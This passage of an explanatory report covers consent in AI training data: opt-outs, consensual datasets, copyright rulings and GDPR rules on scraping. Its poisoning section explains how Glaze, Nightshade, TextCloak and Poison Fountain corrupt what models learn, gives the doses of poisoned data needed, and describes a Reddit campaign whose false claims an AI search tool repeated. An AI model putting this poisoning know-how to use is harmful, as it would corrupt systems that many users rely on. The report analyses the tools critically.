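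These results come closer than the image audits to testing whether scraping without consent makes a model worse. They suggest that the blocked pages did little harm to accuracy and were sometimes useful. However, both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measured the effect of changing the mixture of text, not of reducing the amount. A company that uses nearly all the text it can find might lose more by excluding the blocked pages. The models were also small, and opt-outs have spread since some of these websites were first scraped.

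Larger projects can use this method. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a Swiss family of open language models, reports applying current opt-outs to web pages that Common Crawl had collected years earlier. This removed more tokens from the English data than from the multilingual data, so honouring opt-outs can also change the balance between languages.

### What permission costs

FHIBE shows what full consent involves. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who each signed a consent form, were paid and can withdraw at any time. Xiang and colleagues bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, but rejected almost two-thirds of them. They discarded 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms and 6,868 because the images were poor quality or otherwise failed to meet the project's requirements. Including about $450,000 in fixed costs,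 each published image cost roughly $74, before the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project. At $10.75 an image, a dataset the size of CommonPool would cost about $138 billion.

Paying people also attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images that might show someone other than the person who submitted them. Higher fees for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, may have encouraged false submissions. The removed images were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, so the check changed the make-up of the dataset. In a random sample of 400 of the remaining subjects, the researchers found pictures of 14 online and removed them too.

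FHIBE has its own biases. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, and only 4.4% of the images come from Europe. The pictures are less varied than those in the three datasets collected without consent, with people usually standing near the centre. This is probably why models scored higher on FHIBE for many tasks, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary photographs. FHIBE is meant for testing models, not training them, so it cannot be used to find out whether training on consensual images produces better models.

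For text, using works that are already free to copy is cheaper. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter versions of a model called Comma.

The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training length that had trained on unlicensed text on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on code and academic subjects, but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile covers poorly. People rarely put an open licence on such writing, so the dataset leaves out much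 of what is written about ordinary life.

In a smaller experiment that compares the data more directly, the researchers trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from different datasets. The Common Pile beat the three other openly licensed collections on every test. FineWeb, made from ordinary web pages, beat the Common Pile on most tests but lost on the two that concentrate on academic knowledge. The mixture of subjects therefore matters more than lack of permission, which is unlikely to be what makes web text useful or harmful.

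The supply of open text may limit larger models. Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to 16 times to train the 2-trillion-token version of Comma, which was still competitive with models of the same size and training length. Qwen3 8B was better on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from that of a far longer training run. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters trained only on the Common Pile, which outperformed the similarly sized models it was compared with.

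Developers also disagree about which licences are open enough. The Common Pile accepts licences that require any adapted work to carry the same terms, as Wikipedia's does. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a collection intended mainly for Dutch, excludes text under such licences because a model trained on it might have to carry those terms too. A stricter rule about permission can therefore remove text, such as Wikipedia's, that many volunteers have checked and corrected.

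An open licence is also not the same as consent to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that authors who chose one may never have considered this use. The researchers rejected several large sources because some websites attach open licences to works they do not own. An author's permission does not cover the people the author describes. The Common Pile includes millions of pages of US court decisions, which anyone may copy, but the people in those cases had no say in their publication.

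## Creators who poison their own work against scraping

An opt-out works only if developers obey it, which creators usually cannot check. Some creators therefore alter their work before publishing it, so that a model trained on it learns something wrong. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind one of the best-known tools for this, reports a survey about AI art of 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or take work down. More than half of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers. Most respondents were troubled by scraping without permission or payment, as well as by AI art itself. The researchers recruited respondents through artists' own networks, so people who were already worried may have been more likely to answer.

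Poisoning can have three aims, which press reports often run together:

| Aim | Example | Who is affected if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Make a work useless for training | TextCloak, for text | The developer, who gains little by taking the work |
| Protect a style | Glaze, for pictures | People who try to imitate the artist |
| Damage the model | Nightshade, for pictures | Everyone who uses the model |

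### How Glaze and Nightshade mislead a model

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures. Software first turns each picture into features, which are numbers that describe its content and style, and the model learns which features go with which words. Glaze and Nightshade, tools from a team at the University of Chicago, search for small changes to a picture that people barely notice but that greatly alter its features.

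Glaze shifts an image's features towards another style. A realistic charcoal portrait still looks realistic to a person, but its features may resemble those of an abstract painting by Jackson Pollock, according to the University of Chicago's project website. Someone who trains a model on the altered portraits and asks for the artist's style gets something quite different. Imitators usually fine-tune an existing model on a few dozen pictures or fewer, so the artist may control most of the training data. In the 2023 tests, 93% of the artists surveyed rated the protection successful, and 87.2% did so when only a quarter of an artist's online work was protected. Glaze does little for styles that a model has already learned well, such as impressionism.

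Nightshade alters images so that models learn the wrong content from them. A photograph captioned "dog" still looks like a dog to people, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these photographs draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. Nightshade targets the large models that companies train on pictures from across the web, where one artist's work is a tiny share of the data.

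### Nightshade's measured effect

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested the tool on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures each. With 50 poisoned pictures of one subject, the models drew the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84% of the time. Clean models did so less than 8% of the time. A cruder attack, which only gave pictures the wrong captions, needed 500 to 1,000 of them.

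These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of pictures the models had already been trained on, but the updates were small too. About 0.1% of the pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, have captions that mention dogs. At that rate, an update of 100,000 pictures contains about 100 clean dog pictures, and adding 100 poisoned ones would make half of its dog pictures poisoned.

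A model trained from scratch on a larger collection would need more poison. In the researchers' tests, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures on related subjects, and averaged 2% of it. LAION-Aesthetic has 600 million pictures, of which 0.104% relate to dragons. If the 2% figure still holds at that size, an attack on "dragon" would take

600,000,000 × 0.00104 × 0.02 ≈ 12,500 pictures

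The same calculation for "portrait", which accounts for 3.28% of the pictures, gives about 394,000. Dragons and portraits appear in many clean captions, which counteract the poison, whereas a backdoor's trigger is rare.

The damage spread to related subjects. After 100 poisoned pictures of one subject, Stable Diffusion XL failed on 85% of requests for that subject, 76% for the most closely related subjects (such as "puppy" for "dog") and 5% for distant ones. Rewording a request is therefore a poor way to avoid the poison. When the researchers poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, the model's output became nearly as bad as random noise on standard measures of quality. The 25,000 poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the data used to update the model. Shan and colleagues report that older attacks on classifiers typically used about the same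 share, so degrading a whole model is much harder than corrupting one word.

### How long the protection lasted

In the 2023 paper, the better methods tested for detecting Nightshade pictures missed more than half of them and wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. It also removed the alterations, which makes the pictures usable for training again, and it worked against other tools, including Glaze. By then, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

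Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that imitators could bypass all existing style protections, including Glaze, with little effort and ordinary tools. The Glaze team released an update in response, and warns on its website that Glaze is not a permanent solution.

An update to a protection tool protects only the pictures that artists process again. Even then, anyone who has saved a picture can keep the old version and wait for a better way to clean it. Because a scraper needs only one method that works, the original protection has to withstand future cleaning methods as well as current ones.

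Nightshade could still deter scraping even if developers can defeat it. MediaNama (2024) reported that its makers said they wanted to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures, not to break models. They also argued that a developer who detects a poisoned picture may leave it out, which is what the artist wanted. LightShed weakens this argument, because a developer who can clean a picture doesn't need to leave it out. The strength of the remaining deterrent depends on how much it costs to check and clean billions of pictures.

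### Text that is hard to learn from

Hiding changes is harder in text, because readers see every word. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite questions while leaving their answers unchanged. Training rewarded the rewriter when a second model, fine-tuned on the new text, did badly on clean questions, and penalised rewrites that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. In one mathematics problem, the rewriter added "After locating the other endpoint". Such additions can act as shortcuts that let a model match the training answers without learning how to solve the problems. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples.

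The team tested nine language models with up to 20 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of test questions that one of them, Qwen3-8B, got right.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on TextCloak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
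| Reading (RACE) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 |

Results varied widely around the average. In mathematics, the model kept more than three-quarters of the benefit of fine-tuning, so the text was still useful to whoever took it. In school science and medicine, the model ended up much worse than if it had never seen the text. A tool meant to make data useless can therefore also damage a model. Mixing in clean text from a similar source barely helped. With only 20% of the science data protected, accuracy still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%.

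Zhao and colleagues tested fine-tuning on at most 1,200 examples per dataset, all of them questions with short answers or code. They did not test stories or essays, or pretraining, where a protected page would be one among billions. Raters found the rewritten questions almost as useful as the originals, but a novelist or poet may not accept any change of wording. Nightshade also looked hard to detect when its makers tested it, so TextCloak's resistance to the countermeasures in its paper may not last either.

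### Poison Fountain and the missing evidence

Poison Fountain, the service whose faulty code mostly passed the StarCoder2 filters, started in January 2026 with a broader aim than protecting anyone's work. Futurism reported that month that the project's website endorses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. The project asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to its pages. Red Hot Cyber, citing *The Register*, reported that five people were involved, some of them employees of major AI companies.

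Poison Fountain took encouragement from Anthropic's study of small numbers of poisoned documents. The study supports the project less than it seems to, because it tested backdoors, and making models worse in general, as Poison Fountain aims to do, takes far more poisoned data.

There is no public evidence that Glaze, Nightshade, TextCloak or Poison Fountain has changed a commercial model through its training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a few hundred pages with such material in Common Crawl, but this shows only that crawlers collect it. Companies rarely comment on poisoning, so an effect could go unnoticed.

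The best-known apparent success came through AI search, which can repeat false pages even if no model has trained on them. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search tool falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai had been spreading a rabies story about the vice president, JD Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames the error partly on this campaign and partly on the tool combining several sources badly. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which indicates interest in the group but not how much damage it has done.

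### Protest, self-defence and other people

Three researchers at Monash University in Australia defend some poisoning as civil disobedience in an essay republished by Stuff (2026). They compare it with the Alabama bus boycott and with workers who sabotaged machinery. They argue that if governments let AI companies violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work, breaking the law in response may be justified. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience, though illegal by definition, could help stabilise a constitutional system.

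Rawls also defined civil disobedience as a public act, but poisoning usually works only if it is hidden. Nightshade is partly public. Its makers told Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI about the tool before publishing it, but the artists who use it do not mark their pictures as poisoned.

Self-defence is a simpler justification, since the poisoner need not be protesting against anything. Ben Zhao, who leads the Nightshade project, compared the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that colleagues stop stealing it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The comparison fits Nightshade less well than Glaze, which mainly frustrates the person copying the artist, because a company that trains on a poisoned picture serves the resulting model to all its customers, most of whom did not take the artist's work.

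The Monash researchers acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model could add to the harms that the protest is meant to prevent. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the greater danger is to systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often train on narrower data with fewer checks. If so, the companies that protesters most want to hurt may be the best protected. Even when filtering works, poisoning may mean more work for the people who clean and label data, a concern that Hao (2023) raises.

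The strength of these objections depends on what the poisoner does. An artist who alters a portrait to stop others copying its style puts few other people at risk, but someone who plants false medical advice could injure a patient who has no part in the dispute. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that manipulating models counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

The Australian Federal Police also supports the technique. Its *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a tool that alters images to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or child abuse material.

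### The poisoner's legal position

The law is unsettled, and HubSpot notes there is no direct precedent. The EU's AI Act mainly treats poisoning as something developers must prevent and detect. The Monash researchers point to computer misuse laws in the United States and Britain that might apply to the person who poisons the data, and these can carry criminal penalties.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information or code. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts that are meant to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or that are reckless about whether they will. Legislators wrote both laws with hacking in mind. An artist who posts an altered picture on their own website does not break into a computer, and an AI company's own crawler downloads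 the file. A prosecutor would have to show that publishing the picture counts as an act against the company's computers.

Intent would probably matter a lot. A Glaze user can say that they were trying to protect their style and that any damage to a model was incidental. Someone who joins a campaign whose declared purpose is to damage AI systems would find that harder to argue.

Contracts are a separate risk. The Monash researchers think interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. Those terms normally bind only people who have accepted them, for instance by opening an account, so they may not apply to an artist who has never used the company's products. Someone who plants false material on Reddit or Wikipedia may break those sites' rules.

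## Copyright law and copying for training

Copyright gives the owner of a work the right to control copying, and a developer who collects a book or an article for training makes at least one copy of it. Courts consider whether the developer copied protected expression, how the developer obtained the work, what the copy was for, and whether it harms a market for the original, but not whether the trained model gives correct answers.

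Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it. A chatbot may therefore infringe copyright by repeating a news report word for word, even if the report is accurate, but probably does not infringe by misstating the report in its own words, although this leaves readers worse informed. Accuracy matters to copyright only indirectly, for example because a model that answers well is more likely to replace the works it was trained on.

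### Fair use and the Westlaw headnotes

In the United States, developers mostly rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose.

According to Mondaq, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use when it ruled in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search tool that answered legal questions with passages from judgments. Thomson Reuters declined to license its material,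 according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), so ROSS had a contractor write about 25,000 training memos.

Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor based the questions on thousands of headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* that the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Westlaw's editors had therefore, in effect, supplied both the questions and many of the correct labels.

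The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes matched the memo questions so closely, and the underlying judgments so little, that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying. The appeals court held that these headnotes were original enough for copyright because the editors had chosen which points to include and how to express them. It then went through the four factors:

| Factor | What the court found | Side favoured |
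|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Commercial and barely transformative | Thomson Reuters |
| Kind of work | Published and more factual than fictional | ROSS |
| Amount copied | Whole headnotes, which was more than necessary | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Harm to Westlaw and to a developing market for training licences | Thomson Reuters |

ROSS argued that it copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step and that its users never saw them. The court replied that such copying is justified only when it is necessary to reach something copyright does not protect, such as the functional code that makes two programs compatible. ROSS already had about ten million judgments that anyone may copy, and used the headnotes because they made the questions easier to write. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, as quoted by the National Law Review. The editors' work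 presumably made the tool better, and therefore a stronger competitor to Westlaw.

The ruling does not decide the cases about chatbots. In a footnote, the court distinguished ROSS's tool, which could only return existing passages, from models that write new text. The case now goes back to the trial court for the remaining issues and damages.

### Books from shops and pirate libraries

Two California judges ruled on language models in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over books that Anthropic had collected in a central library and used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup treated each kind of copying separately, as Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains:

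- **Training on the books** was fair use. Alsup called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person who reads books, remembers their themes and style, and writes something new.
- **Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought** was also fair use. The scans saved space and made the books searchable, and Anthropic destroyed the paper copies and did not share the files.
- **Keeping millions of pirated books in the library** was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought them, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them.

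Alsup did not decide whether downloading a pirated book solely to train on it could be fair use.

Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, which may be the largest copyright class settlement in history. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays roughly $3,100 before fees for each of about 482,000 works. It covers past copying but not the models' outputs, and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the court it had not used those datasets to train any commercially released language model. If so, the pirated data had no effect on those models' answers.

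Kadrey v. Meta concerned Meta's use of books from a similar pirate library to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market. He thought a better-argued case could succeed by showing market dilution, in which a model produces so many competing works that the originals sell fewer copies. Alsup had dismissed the same concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. Chhabria objected that one person with a language model can produce far more than any pupil, with far less effort.

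The comparison with pupils is weak on this point because dilution depends on volume. But volume alone doesn't prove lost sales. In a third California case, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Their lawyer told a hearing on 21 October 2026 that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the publishers could not name any instance of market harm. Someone who requests a comic verse for a birthday card might never have paid for a song. Judge Eumi Lee did not rule that day. Atkins (2026) reports in *'I Can't Get An Answer'* that she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at another hearing on 30 October.

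The case against Meta also continues, on a different issue. The authors allege that while Meta was downloading books with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, it was also sending parts of them to other users. In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors add that claim, which concerns how Meta obtained the books, not how it used them to train Llama.

### Whether an unpaid licence fee counts as harm

A developer who trains on a work without permission pays no licence fee. Judges disagree about whether the unpaid fee counts as market harm to the owner under the fourth fair use factor.

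The objection to counting lost licence fees against fair use is that doing so assumes the conclusion. The owner loses a fee only if the developer owed one, and the developer owed one only if the training was not fair use. Chhabria refused to count the fees for this reason. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might emerge, but ruled that copyright law gives authors no right to profit from it. Judge Lee had raised a related difficulty in the lyrics case in March 2025, when she refused to order an early halt to the use of the lyrics. She said the publishers wanted her to define a licensing market before it was settled whether training was fair use, Brittain (2025) reported.

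The Third Circuit did count the missing licence fees. Thomson Reuters was already using its headnotes to train its own AI products, and the court took this as evidence that they were valuable as training data. The lack of licences to other companies did not prove that there was no market, and ROSS had the burden of proving fair use. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) notes that the court never addressed the circularity objection. It suggests that the rulings can be reconciled by treating missing fees as irrelevant if the use is transformative but potentially decisive if it is not. In *ROSS*, the fees probably made little difference to the outcome, because the court also found harm to Westlaw itself.

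Publishers answer the circularity objection by pointing to existing deals. David Buttle, who founded a coalition for publisher licensing, says in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have paid publishers for similar content and uses. That shows news text has a price, but companies may also pay to avoid a lawsuit. If a developer thinks it has a 40% chance of losing a case that would cost it $10 million, it makes sense to pay up to $4 million for a licence, even if a court would have found the training fair. A deal may also include things other than training, such as access to new articles. Baker Botts expects courts to examine such details much as they examine licences in patent cases.

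### The cases against OpenAI

The next major ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the lawsuits by the *New York Times*, other publishers and authors against OpenAI. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, its investor Microsoft and a group of news organisations each asked him to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI also filed a motion against the book authors, who asked for a partial ruling in their favour in the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) gives 6 November as the due date for the last briefs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers were still waiting for a decision at the start of that month.

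PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one for every 830,000 chats. The publishers instead counted the articles that the companies had taken, which came to 10.8 million. OpenAI's figure suggests that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles exactly, but it leaves out close paraphrases and does not show whether copying the articles for training was lawful.

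Internal documents support the publishers on market harm. The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive, period", meaning that they replace publishers' own. Microsoft found that people clicked through to the *New York Times* and *Daily News* sites 83–93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine. This drop is better evidence about the effects of search than of training, because a chatbot that searches the web can keep readers from a site even if no developer trained on it.

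The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, telling the court that the benefits of training on such text "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). The *New York Times* replied that AI and creators can both thrive if AI companies pay for what they use. Judge Stein does not have to follow the department's view.

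### Europe's exception for data mining

The European Union has a specific rule instead of a general fairness test. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The developer must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have opted out by reserving the right to copy it for this purpose. If an opt-out is valid, the developer can no longer rely on the exception, whereas in the United States an opt-out does not by itself decide whether training is fair use.

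The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the exception covers training a language model. In its first generative AI case, Like Company v. Google, a Hungarian website operator complained about Google's chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended leaving the training questions unanswered because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the operator's articles. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that he nevertheless considered training to be allowed, in principle, under the exception. The conditions on access and opt-outs would still apply, and exceptional cases could fail a further test of whether the copying unfairly harms the owner.

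Most of the opinion concerns Gemini's use of articles it looks up while answering. Szpunar thinks this may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original (Society for Computers & Law, *AI chatbots using online news articles*). Reporting only the facts does not infringe those rights. The opinion is not binding, but the court follows most such opinions and should rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*).

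The definition of an opt-out could matter as much as the exception itself. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) interprets the opinion as supporting opt-outs written in ordinary language in a website's terms. If the court agrees, counts of robots.txt files understate how many sites have opted out, and developers will need software that can read legal terms.

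The council also complains that publishers cannot enforce their rights without knowing what developers have used. Training on an article leaves no public record, and a chatbot's output is ambiguous evidence of what it was trained on. The Indian news agency ANI faced this problem when it showed a Delhi court ChatGPT answers that resembled its articles. Most of the articles were newer than the models' training data, so the judge took the preliminary view that ChatGPT had found them online. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that he refused an injunction and provisionally treated training as permitted research, provided the copies came from lawful sources.

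### Whether a trained model contains copies

In November 2025, two European courts disagreed on whether a trained model contains copies of works. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The regional court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this made their parameters a copy. The text and data mining exception did not cover this copy, because it applies to copies made for analysis and not to a lasting copy inside the model. The judgment was open to appeal.

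In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain. The High Court rejected this argument because the model's parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over images in which early versions of the model had imitated its watermark. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

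The rulings differ partly because the evidence did. ChatGPT's answers showed that particular lyrics could be recovered from the models, whereas Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion's parameters contained its pictures. If other courts follow the Munich court, memorisation will become a legal risk even when a model rarely reproduces a work in use. Developers would then have a stronger reason to remove repeated texts before training, which would probably reduce word-for-word copying but might also make models worse at quoting a poem or a statute correctly.

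### Licensing, buying and avoiding

The effect of these rulings on training data is still mostly inferred. A developer who wants to reduce the legal risk can pay for a licence, buy copies or train on material that anyone may use, and each choice would change the mix of text.

Licensing favours large AI companies and large publishers. Sher Tremonte warns that it may cost too much for start-ups and mid-sized firms, and points to OpenAI's deal with the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, reportedly worth over $250 million. A publisher with a large archive is also easier to negotiate with than thousands of bloggers, so licensed data would probably contain more professional news and less informal writing. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a hasty ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals,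 without resolving questions of creators' consent and revenue sharing.

Buying books is much cheaper if other courts follow Alsup. At an assumed $20 each, the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would have cost about $10 million before scanning costs, less than 1% of what the company agreed to pay. Authors would get at most their usual royalty, and nothing from second-hand copies. Buying works for books, but most web pages are not sold as single copies.

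The most direct lesson from ROSS is to avoid protected material. The National Law Review's *Westlaw Headnotes Meet AI Training* recommends that developers consider whether they need such material and whether licensed or public-domain alternatives exist. ROSS could have used the judgments and paid lawyers to write fresh questions. That would have cost more but would not necessarily have made the tool less accurate. For general language models, the Common Pile experiments suggest that openly licensed text works well for academic subjects but covers everyday life poorly. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, honouring opt-outs reduced small models' accuracy only slightly.

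The rulings also give developers a reason to record where their data came from. ROSS was held responsible for its contractor's copying, so the National Law Review advises developers to demand proof of origin and legal guarantees from data suppliers. The same records would help developers trace a faulty source, although licensed or purchased text can still contain errors.

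## Privacy law and unlawfully processed personal data

A developer who licenses a newspaper's archive has permission from the publisher but not from the people in the articles. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives those people rights. It covers any information about an identifiable person, even if identifying them requires other information. The GDPR has no general exception for information that is already public, so a developer who scrapes a page with someone's name or photograph on it has to comply.

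### Legal grounds for scraping

The GDPR allows the use of personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Consent is the best known, but it rarely works for scraping because the developer has no contact with the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes this view in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Posting on an open web page does not count as consent to scraping, and neither does the lack of a robots.txt file. EU copyright law, by contrast, allows data mining unless the rightsholder opts out.

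Private developers mostly rely on a different ground, legitimate interests, which does not require them to ask anyone first. They must meet three conditions:

1. The interest is lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot can qualify.
2. The developer needs the personal data for that purpose. If artificial data or a narrower crawl would work equally well and intrude less, the developer should use that instead.
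3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest. Lawyers call this the balancing test.

The balancing test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's view, users can expect AI developers to use their posts if the platform is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells them that scraping may happen. They cannot reasonably expect this if the platform blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI training on its users' data. A robots.txt file can therefore help a website's users, though its absence does not count against them.

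Safeguards also affect whether a company can rely on legitimate interests to process personal data. A company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, cannot rely on them. A company training a text model generally can if it uses only pages that people clearly chose to make public, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. In the EDPB's example, the company also leaves out works whose owners have opted out under copyright law, so ignoring those opt-outs could weaken its case for relying on legitimate interests.

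Developers must also tell people that they are using their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A public notice may be enough for millions of unnamed forum users whose posts go back 20 years. A developer who scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, should contact each of them.

Processing information about health, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation requires a further exemption. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Applied strictly, this ruling could make almost any large web scrape unlawful, since audits of scraped datasets have found plenty of sensitive data.

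Another of the court's rulings limited a search engine's duties to what its operator had the power to do, and the EDPB suggests that the same reasoning might help a developer who collects sensitive data only by accident. The developer would still have to filter the data before training, delete any sensitive items it found, test the model for leaks and monitor its output. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption. A court could also reject the comparison, because a search engine links to a page, whereas training may store the page's contents in a model.

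### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) what should happen to a model whose developer had processed personal data unlawfully. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer depends largely on whether the finished model still contains personal data. If it does not, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

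Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though nobody could find a separate record of it there. The Munich court later took a similar view of memorised song lyrics. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests for every person in its training data:

- The likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- So is the likelihood that someone could obtain the data by questioning the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

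Regulators should consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model, given the method's cost, the time it takes and the available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can access. GPT-J-6B, which reproduced real email addresses from Enron, would presumably fail such testing.

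A low average risk is not enough, because the tests apply to each person. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 people who each appear on one page and finds no leaks. Someone whose telephone number appears on 5,000 pages could still be at risk, since models memorise repeated text more easily. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. If the developer's records do not support the claim of anonymity, a regulator may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data.

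Some models cannot be anonymous because they are designed to reproduce personal data. One example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

### What follows when the training was unlawful

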